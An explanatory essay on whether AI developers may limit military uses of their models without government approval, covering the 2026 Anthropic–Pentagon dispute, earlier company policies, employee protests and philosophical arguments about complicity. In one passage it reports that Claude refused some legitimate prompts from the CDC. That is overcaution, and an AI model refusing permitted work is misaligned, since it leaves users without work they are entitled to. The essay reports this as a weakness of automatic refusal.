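# The case for AI developers restricting military uses without waiting for state approval

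## What a developer restriction is and how the question arose

A developer restriction is a limit that an AI company itself places on what customers may do with its model, beyond what the law requires. The companies concerned, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, build large language models: general-purpose systems that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks through other programs. An army can put the same model to work on payroll, on intelligence reports or on planning a strike. Some developers have responded by forbidding certain military uses, including uses that no statute bans and that a government wants. Whether a company is justified in doing this without waiting for the state to agree became a matter of open conflict in 2026, when the US Department of Defense moved to expel Anthropic from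 its systems over two such limits. (The government has also called the department the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" covers both names.)

A limit counts as a developer restriction only if it goes beyond the law. A clause that forbids customers to break surveillance law, for instance, does not qualify. Legal experts cited in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, consider it lawful for US agencies to buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which can amount in practice to mass surveillance. A clause that bans all mass surveillance therefore goes beyond the law.

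Companies usually write their restrictions into a usage policy, the rules a customer accepts when it uses the model. The opposite is an "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets the government use the model for every purpose the law permits. Officials and journalists also call this "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes." Some wording falls between the two. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon includes a statement that its technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, so it is hardly a restriction.

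A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human taking part in the decision. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a similar category. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the directive distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", an operator selects the targets and the weapon engages only those. With a human "on the loop", the weapon engages by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The Pentagon therefore has an approval process for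 fully autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so a developer that rules them out is stricter than the Pentagon's own rules.

### Four kinds of limit

Developers can limit military use by refusing to sell, by setting contract terms in advance, by training or filtering the model so that it refuses, or by approving uses case by case. These methods differ mainly in who enforces the limit.

A company can enforce a restriction itself by refusing to sell. It does not need the customer's cooperation or any knowledge of what the customer would have done. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.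 Refusing to sell blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones, and it cannot restrict the use of a model that anyone can download.

Contract terms let the customer keep the model but prohibit specific uses. They depend first on the customer's compliance, and then on the developer's legal remedies if a breach is discovered. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work is the leading example. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government, describes the policy in detail, and the account is largely undisputed. By January 2026 the policy was looser than the one for ordinary commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal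 autonomous warfare. The court called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon used its model, Claude, so a prohibited use could have gone undetected by the company.

Training and filtering enforce restrictions within the product itself. Training makes the model decline certain requests, while separate filters detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Both apply at the moment of use, whether or not the customer agrees with the limit. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the district court, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and nothing in the record indicated that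 the agency suspected malice or even negligence. The episode shows the weakness of automatic refusal, which can stop a legitimate user who asks about dangerous things.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, had much less of this. Its monitoring safeguard recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. A developer can also give up such limits by contract. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google's 2026 agreement requires the company to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a scientist at the company's research unit Google DeepMind, described the agreement in similar terms and added that Google could not veto uses. Whether a filter restricts the government therefore depends partly on who controls its settings.

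Under case-by-case approval, the customer asks the developer about a particular use, and the developer's staff decide whether it goes ahead. The only example from the 2026 dispute is contested. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. The district court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the chain of operational decisions apart from its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the company had never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". Even on Michael's account, the call would have been to relax a standing prohibition. But a commander in the middle of an operation may still see little difference between calling for an exception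 to a ban and asking permission.

The choice of method affects how much power a developer has over any one mission. With case-by-case approval, the company can halt a particular attack, but under a prohibition agreed before the contract begins, it cannot halt an attack that falls within the permitted uses. An argument that justifies the prohibition may therefore be much too weak to justify case-by-case approval.

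### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that developers are justified in restricting military use can mean three things.

The weakest version of the claim is that a developer may restrict military uses without wronging anyone. The government would remain free to buy elsewhere, and rival developers would remain free to take the work. To refute this claim, a critic would have to show that any company that sells to the state owes it every lawful use of what it sells, or at least that some emergency or special dependence creates such an obligation.

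In a stronger version, the developer has a duty to restrict and would do wrong by supplying the model for the use in question. Anyone with a duty to refuse is also permitted to refuse, so a sound argument for the duty also establishes the permission. But the duty has an awkward consequence that the permission lacks, because it applies to every developer in the same position. If Anthropic was obliged to withhold its model from fully autonomous weapons in 2026, then a rival with an equally unreliable model was too, and it was at fault if it accepted an "any lawful use" term without some other effective safeguard.

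A developer has authority over military uses of its model if it is the right body to decide them, so that the government ought to accept its decision as final. A developer may be permitted to refuse a use, or even have a duty to refuse it, without having this authority. A doctor, for example, may have a duty to take no part in executions but no standing to decide whether the state carries them out. To establish authority, one has to show that the developer is better placed to decide than other bodies, for example because it knows more or answers more directly to the people affected. Authority also doesn't imply a duty to restrict, since a developer with the right to decide may allow the use.

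Much of the quarrel in 2026 was about which of these claims Anthropic was making. Amodei appealed to duty when he wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" give way. He also disclaimed authority, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it is entitled to choose contractors who share its vision. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Both men had a stake in how the limits were described, since Amodei gained if they were seen as a supplier acting on its conscience and Hegseth gained if they were seen as a company taking power that wasn't its own.

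The disagreement is about practical effects as well as words. Even if a company claims no authority, its refusal can work as a veto when the customer has no other supplier. How close it comes to a veto depends on how many other suppliers could do the job, how quickly the customer could switch, and whether the company has restricted a whole category of use or reserved a say over particular operations.

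### Company bans up to 2025

Disputes over military AI at technology companies predate the chatbots of the 2020s. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed its adoption of machine learning, and that September Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools that analysed drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and stay out of the business of war, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the contract run out in March 2019 and not renew it, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google was still seeking military customers, and Greene's division was pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud deal worth billions of dollars.

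Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These limits applied to what Google itself would design or deploy, and they left much open to interpretation. For instance, software for analysing drone footage does not obviously have injury as its "principal purpose", even when the analysis is used in choosing targets. Google decided such questions itself and could change the text at any time.

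OpenAI's written policy was stricter at first, and until January 2024 it listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had removed the phrase that week. The Decoder compared the two versions and found that the new one still forbade people to use the service to harm themselves or others, with weapons development as an example. An OpenAI spokesman, Niko Felix, said the change was part of a revision meant to produce universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but he would not comment on whether the general ban on harming others still excluded military use. After the change, a customer could no longer tell from the policy whether OpenAI permitted, say, logistics planning for a combat unit.

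Google followed on 4 February 2025, when it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Meta made a similar change. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, wrote that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all begun by banning military use of their models and had since lifted the restriction. This overstates Google's original position, since its principles expressly allowed several kinds of military work, but all three companies did loosen their restrictions. They needed no outside approval to adopt the restrictions or to drop them, so a restriction that a company announces on its website is weak evidence of what it will do a few years later.

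In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its adoption of advanced AI. Anthropic had already stated in June 2024 that it was the first to deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones, on the government's classified networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Claude Gov had been in use since March 2025. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force when a Pentagon security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms, but it had been one of the Pentagon's most willing suppliers, and its policy allowed offensive cyber operations. Its case therefore differs from that of the Google employees who had wanted no part in war.

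### The dispute of 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The district court found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

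The first exception was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei contrasted this with lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which the company supported, and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The second was fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that choose and attack their targets automatically, with people "out of the loop entirely". He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence, but he thought present models were too unreliable for them. The second exception is therefore provisional, unlike the first, because better models and proper oversight could in principle remove the reason for it.

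Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026 Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy by instructing the department, in its new AI strategy, to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The demand then applied to Anthropic's competitors as well. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said, in remarks that the press connected with the talks, that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

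Accounts differ on what prompted the demand. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on press reports, traced it to an Anthropic inquiry about the Pentagon's use of Claude, which led officials to fear that the company might try to block uses it disliked. The Service also cited reports that Claude had played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If the inquiry concerned that operation, it came too late to cause the demand, which the court dates to the previous autumn, though it may have hardened an existing position. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or the model's competence. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, however, Amodei had told it that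 Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Claude as essential to national security, and compel the company to supply it without the restrictions.

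Amodei refused in the public statement of 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that its product was indispensable to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting operations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he had turned down the government's "best and final offer", and the Pentagon's top official for research and technology responded on social media by calling him "a liar" with "a God-complex".

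At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Both men said they were acting because Anthropic was trying to dictate to the armed forces, when such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

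A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Congress created the power in 2010 because it was concerned that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The statute defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation's legal effect was much narrower than what Hegseth had posted on X: it barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it did not affect a defence contractor's use of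 Claude for work unconnected with its Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon made a second designation under a separate procurement statute.

Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, which mixes quite different kinds of limits. He counted it as a risk that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that it had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which was his reading of the conversation on 4 December. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. That would require technical control over the deployed model, but Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Michael also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of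 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the latest draft contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court struck down one designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other in September, so as of December 2026 the Pentagon can still keep the company's products out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, and the petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

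## The argument from moral complicity

When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms "in good conscience", he relied on a kind of argument that philosophers have developed for arms dealers, weapons engineers and aid workers. It turns on complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. For an AI developer it has four premises:

1. Some military uses of an AI model are wrong even where the law allows them.
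2. A developer that supplies its model for such a use knowingly contributes to a wrong.
3. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong needs a justification for doing so.
4. The state's approval of the use does not amount to a justification by itself.

If all four hold, a developer with no other justification ought to withhold its model from that use, whatever the government has decided.

The first premise is hard to deny in general, since laws have permitted slavery and other wrongs. It is harder to show that a particular military use is wrong, and the two uses that Anthropic excluded in 2026 need different arguments. If mass surveillance with data that agencies may lawfully buy is wrong, it is wrong because it harms the privacy and political freedom of the people watched. Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is that they are unacceptable for now because present models make too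 many mistakes, so a commander who relied on one would endanger civilians and friendly troops. Someone who thought the models were reliable enough could accept the rest of the argument but see no wrong in these weapons for a developer to be complicit in.

State approval might matter in two ways. A government may hold that its approval makes the use permissible, but that is a weak defence when the same government carries out the use, because the accused party would be acquitting itself. Approval can also be evidence. The Pentagon has intelligence and military lawyers that a software company lacks, so its judgement that a use is justified gives the developer some reason to doubt its own contrary view. How much reason depends on whether the officials asked if the use was right or only if it was legal, and an "any lawful use" term refers only to legality. (A government may also claim obedience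 because voters chose it. That is a claim about authority, and a use can be wrong even if the body that ordered it had the authority to do so.)

### How much blame a helper bears

The second and third premises treat contributing as a yes-or-no matter, but a cloud provider that hosts an army's email is plainly in a different position from a firm that builds its targeting software. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) offer a way to grade such cases. They draw on philosophy, law and experience of emergency medicine in conflict zones, and one of their main examples is the aid organisations that worked in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide.

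Lepora and Goodin argue that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it, even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims or joining in the act. How much blame the helper deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution was or might have been, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

A helper is responsible only if they acted voluntarily, knew or should have known that they were contributing, and knew or should have known that the other person's act was wrong. "Should have known" covers only what the helper was able to find out. If any condition fails completely, the helper bears no responsibility and no blame. In one of the book's examples, a man shoots a woman because someone else has threatened to kill his wife. The gunman has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so the person who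 made the threat bears more of the blame.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the relation as an equation:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the wrong, CF the contribution and SP the shared purpose. Lepora and Goodin's own verbal formula is looser, because it makes blame a "function of" the four factors without specifying how they combine. It is also *pro tanto*, meaning it measures blame before anyone weighs the good the act may have done.

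The equation fits Lepora and Goodin's text on the central point, because setting RF to zero removes all the blame. But a helper who shared the wrongdoer's purpose and contributed nothing would still get a positive score from the second term, whereas they hold that acts which could never make a causal difference are not complicity, though they may be blameworthy in some other way. The equation therefore applies only to people who have made at least a potential contribution. The second term also leaves out badness, so unless the measure of purpose already allows for it, sharing a petty thief's aims would add as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. The equation is safer for comparing cases than for measuring blame.

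### Three developers

Suppose an army uses a language model to choose people to kill, checks the results carelessly, and kills civilians. The numbers below run from 0 to 1 and are illustrative.

| What the developer did | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a general model under an "any lawful use" term | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Tuned a model for targeting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
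| Sold a general model with a prohibition, which the army secretly broke | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Learned of the breach and kept supplying | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.072 |

The developer that tuned a model for targeting bears far more blame than the one that sold a general model, and this doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. It knew more about the use, was closer to the killing and did work that mattered more to the killing. Its shared purpose is low because it wanted the system to find targets, not to kill civilians. Even if that factor were zero, its blame would be 0.36, nine times the general seller's. If it had adopted a wrongful plan as its own, it would be worse than complicit. The online summary gives the example of consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. It classes them as co-principals, who commit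 the wrong together with the regime.

Many real requests fall between selling a general model and building a weapon. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which emerged from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A developer that trains a model to refuse less deliberately removes a barrier, although it has not designed the model for any one operation. It knows that the model will now fulfil some requests that the ordinary model would have declined, so it contributes more to the resulting uses and bears more responsibility for them.

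The figure for the general seller is the least certain. If the army could choose among several equally good models, a contribution of 0.1 might be too high. If only one advanced model was running on its classified networks, 0.4 might be fairer, and the blame would rise to 0.16. The general seller also has a defence that the equation leaves out. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, reports the philosopher Jeff McMahan's argument that taxpayers whose government fights an unjust war are justified in paying their taxes because the money also serves many worthy aims. A company could point out that its model also handles army payroll and veterans' medical records. However, a developer can sell the model for payroll and exclude targeting in the contract, whereas taxpayers cannot withhold the share of their taxes that goes to the war. When the developer can separate the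 uses, the good ones do not justify supplying the model for the bad ones. The defence applies again if the customer insists on all or nothing, as the Pentagon did in February 2026. The developer must then weigh the good uses against the bad ones.

A prohibition lowers a developer's blame mainly by lowering its responsibility, because a developer may usually rely on a customer's promise. The prohibition protects the developer less when there is less reason to rely on that promise. A developer that keeps supplying after learning of a breach knows more than the general seller did, and its blame is higher in the table. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have known of a particular breach, and on Lepora and Goodin's test nobody can say that it should have known. But it knew when it signed that it would be unable to check, and ignorance is a weaker defence when the developer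 arranged it. Its blame therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the Pentagon when it signed, given what it knew of the Pentagon's conduct and of the harm that a breach would do.

### Arms makers and engineers

Weapons manufacturers faced these questions long before AI developers did. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, argued that civilian engineers come under the same moral rules as soldiers. Just war theory covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight, and its rules on fighting require soldiers to distinguish between combatants and civilians and to keep harm proportionate. Engineers who neither fight nor give orders have what Fichtelberg calls second-order responsibility, like that of an accessory to a crime. He rejects "I was only doing my job" for the same reason that military courts since Nuremberg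 have rejected "following orders": a duty to an employer or client doesn't cancel a person's other duties. This supports the fourth premise, since a government customer is also a client.

Fichtelberg's account of which products are off limits supports the argument less. He holds that some weapons, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, are inherently immoral because nobody could use them without cruelty or indiscriminate killing. Building these is wrong whoever the customer is. He places most weapons on a scale between these and purely defensive equipment. In his view, an engineer who designs "a perfectly normal weapon of war" is not responsible if someone turns it on civilians, and strict liability (responsibility without fault) would be absurd for products that are meant to do harm. Designing dual-use equipment becomes wrong when the designers know it will be used specifically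 or primarily for illegitimate purposes.

By that test, selling an army a general-purpose language model is not complicity in whatever the army later does with it, because most of the model's uses are innocent. The developer would need to know more about what the army intends. A customer's insistence on deleting a ban on a particular use is weak evidence that it plans that use, because an organisation may want to keep an option open without planning to use it. The Pentagon said it wanted "all lawful uses" wording for operational flexibility.

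Autonomous weapons that run on unreliable models are a harder case, and the closest parallel is Fichtelberg's discussion of landmines. Mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, so nearly every use of them is wrong. But he allows that they may be acceptable in places civilians do not enter, such as the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. An autonomous weapon that often misidentifies people might likewise be acceptable against incoming missiles over open sea. Just war theory would then support a ban on autonomous weapons near civilians. A developer that bans them everywhere needs a further reason, such as being unable to confine the weapon to safe places once it has supplied the model.

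Byrne's *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?* deals with companies instead of individual engineers. He argues that people excuse the arms industry because of an old assumption that only sovereign states control war and weapons, so responsibility passes to the state when it buys the weapons. Byrne thinks this assumption no longer holds, because large manufacturers sell across the world, lobby the governments that buy from them, and in some cases have more power than many states. He concludes that a company should answer for any harm from its products that it could have foreseen and prevented.

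Byrne supports the claim that state approval does not excuse a supplier, but he finds that arms makers fail the usual tests of corporate social responsibility and calls for outside regulation rather than self-regulation. His worry about manufacturers that are stronger than their customers would apply to an AI company deciding which wars its model may be used in. Much of his evidence concerns small arms, which are used in civil wars and by child soldiers, and it does not easily apply to a software contract with a company's own government.

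Bazargan defines war profiteers as those who gain substantially from an unjust war by selling goods or services that support it, trading in resources seized during it, or selling reconstruction afterwards. Some profiteers contribute to the war. Others, whom he calls opportunistic, only take advantage of it, for instance by leasing a diamond mine that a warlord had already captured. Bazargan argues that even they owe the victims what they should have paid for the resources. If he is right, a company can have duties to victims even if it did not make the war worse.

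This argument applies poorly to AI, though it would be a useful reply to a supplier that says its sales made no difference. The duty to pay back arises because the diamonds belonged to the victims, whereas the Pentagon does not pay for software with money taken from the people it watches or attacks. Bazargan also accepts that one can profit innocently from an unjust war. Some American universities gained students who enrolled to avoid the Vietnam draft, and he does not count them as profiteers. To show that a developer's revenue is tainted, one must first show that the sale was wrong, which was the point in dispute.

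### The employees' letters

Staff at AI companies have made the complicity argument in public more often than their employers have. In the 2018 letter against Project Maven, reproduced in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, Google employees told their chief executive, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Diane Greene had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that once it was delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. Their claim that the company would foreseeably contribute to such uses is reasonable, since software that finds vehicles in drone footage is obviously useful for choosing what to strike.

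In the 2018 letter, the signatories also wanted Google to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The argument from complicity supports that demand only if all warfare is wrong, or if a supplier can never tell just uses from unjust ones. The signatories also addressed the point that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. They replied that this made the project no less risky for Google, whose history and motto set it apart. That reply concerns Google's reputation and leaves open whether a company does wrong by supplying what others would supply anyway.

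The employees who signed the letters of February 2026 asked for much less. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* described one, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight. More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models, as The Decoder reported. The joint letter began with about 225 names, and Fortune (2026) later counted nearly 900. These demands match the four premises closely, since the signatories asked their employers not to supply models for particular uses that they considered wrong.

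By April, when Google was negotiating over classified work, its employees had taken a broader position. More than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a new letter (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). They wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (SiliconANGLE, *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military*, 2026). They thought the limits Google had proposed for the contract were unenforceable, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They concluded that Google had to refuse all classified work to guarantee that it did not become "associated with such harms", which might otherwise occur without employees knowing or being able to stop them (The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive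 to block US military AI use*, 2026).

The April letter has a good answer to developers who plead ignorance, which is that a company that can foresee that it won't know how its technology is used has to decide based on the risk. But the employees asked for a guarantee, which is too high a standard. No maker of computers, vehicles or radios can guarantee that an army won't misuse them, and few people think every such sale is wrong. A sound version of the argument would need estimates of how likely and how grave the wrongful uses were. The letter's word "associated" is also loose, because it can cover mere closeness to a wrongdoer. Lepora and Goodin call such closeness consorting when it makes no causal contribution to the wrong, and they distinguish it from complicity, although it may look bad.

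A few employees left their jobs to end their own contribution. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal because she objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting Google's agreement from the inside before he left. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October 2026 because of the company's current military contracts. Resigning fits Fichtelberg's view that the duty rests largely on the engineer's own conscience and choice of employer. But resignations do not establish what the company should do, and neither does the number of signatures on a letter, which shows how many employees found the argument convincing.

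Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, take a much broader view of who is involved. They borrow Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to or benefits from a system of injustice without controlling it. On this view, AI researchers are implicated in the harm AI weapons do even when they work on basic research at universities, because military funding shapes the field and its results are used in weapons. They say the idea is not meant to assign blame. This makes it easier to accept but also less useful here, because it covers nearly everyone in the field and so a company cannot use it to decide which contract to refuse.

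### Whether a replaceable supplier does wrong

According to the second premise, the developer contributes to a wrong. The moral form of the replacement objection supposes that a rival with an equally capable model is ready to sign the same contract. If the first developer refuses, the army gets its system anyway and the same people suffer, while the developer loses the revenue and any influence over how the army uses the model. If the rival is less careful, more people may die than if the first developer had stayed. On this view, the developer that refuses keeps its conscience clean at the victims' expense. The objection assumes that rivals would step in, and whether they did so after February 2026 is a separate, factual question.

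The objection has some force even for people who do not judge acts by their results alone. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, by Christensen, calls it the inconsequence argument and discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers and offers to spare nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Many people who hold that killing an innocent person is normally wrong, whatever good it does, think the traveller may accept. They would not let him kill somebody in the next village to save the twenty. The difference seems to be that the one villager was going to die anyway, so it can matter morally that an act changes nothing for the victim. The philosopher Victor Tadros changed the case so that the soldier intends to kill only one villager and offers the traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. Shooting the villager then seems plainly wrong,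 even though it again leaves the victim no worse off. An arms seller resembles this second traveller in that the sale adds only the seller's gain. But the case does not settle the matter, because the traveller intends the death, while the seller usually only foresees it.

Under Lepora and Goodin's framework, a replaceable supplier bears less blame, but still some. They call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in some of the ways things might have gone. A back-up assassin counts as a potential contributor, because the first assassin might have missed. A developer with a ready rival is in a similar position, since the rival's model might have arrived late or worked less well. Byrne's account is more vulnerable to the objection that a rival would have supplied the model anyway.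 He ties responsibility partly to conditions without which the harm would not have occurred, and a perfectly replaceable supplier's contribution is not such a condition, although he also counts actions that make harm more likely.

Christensen first points out that it is hard to know that a sale will make no difference. Other sellers must offer the same goods, in the same quantity, at the same time and at no higher price. Even a small discount leaves the buyer with money to spend on something else. Christensen argues that until a seller has looked into all this, it should presume that supplying a regime with weapons will do harm. An AI developer would have to ask whether a rival's model is already cleared for classified networks, how long the switch would take and how well the replacement performs the particular task.

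Christensen's main answer applies even when the seller has checked and the sale leaves the number of deaths unchanged. People living under an oppressive regime may learn that a foreign company or government is arming it, and may reasonably conclude that the seller gives their lives little weight. Christensen calls the resulting injury an expressed harm. It depends on how the victims reasonably read the seller's attitude, so a seller can inflict it while privately caring about them. It occurs only if the victims experience it, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has to count it. Each additional seller can add to this harm, even if its weapons would only replace another's. If five countries offer tear gas to a police force that will buy from only one of them, the protesters can feel slighted by all five. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended the sale of tear gas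 to Hong Kong by saying that the police could have bought it from the United States. At most, this shows that the police would have had tear gas anyway, not that Britain's sale caused no expressed harm.

Christensen acknowledges that the answer has limits. It concerns "outlaw states", by which he means oppressive and aggressive regimes, though he uses the term broadly enough to include any state likely to use the weapons against its own people. An expressed harm is also just one consideration among others, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

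### Does the answer carry over to a general-purpose model?

Tear gas has one main purpose, so a protester can tell what its sale means. The sale of a language model that an army might use for translation or fuel orders sends no such message. It would be unreasonable for someone in a war zone to feel insulted because an American company had sold the Pentagon a text-drafting tool. Secrecy is a second obstacle. If the military uses the model on classified networks, the people it harms may never find out whose model it was, and an expressed harm doesn't exist unless someone experiences it. Christensen replies that there are independent reasons to demand openness about arms sales. This is a good argument for openness, but people still can't be insulted by a sale they don't know about.

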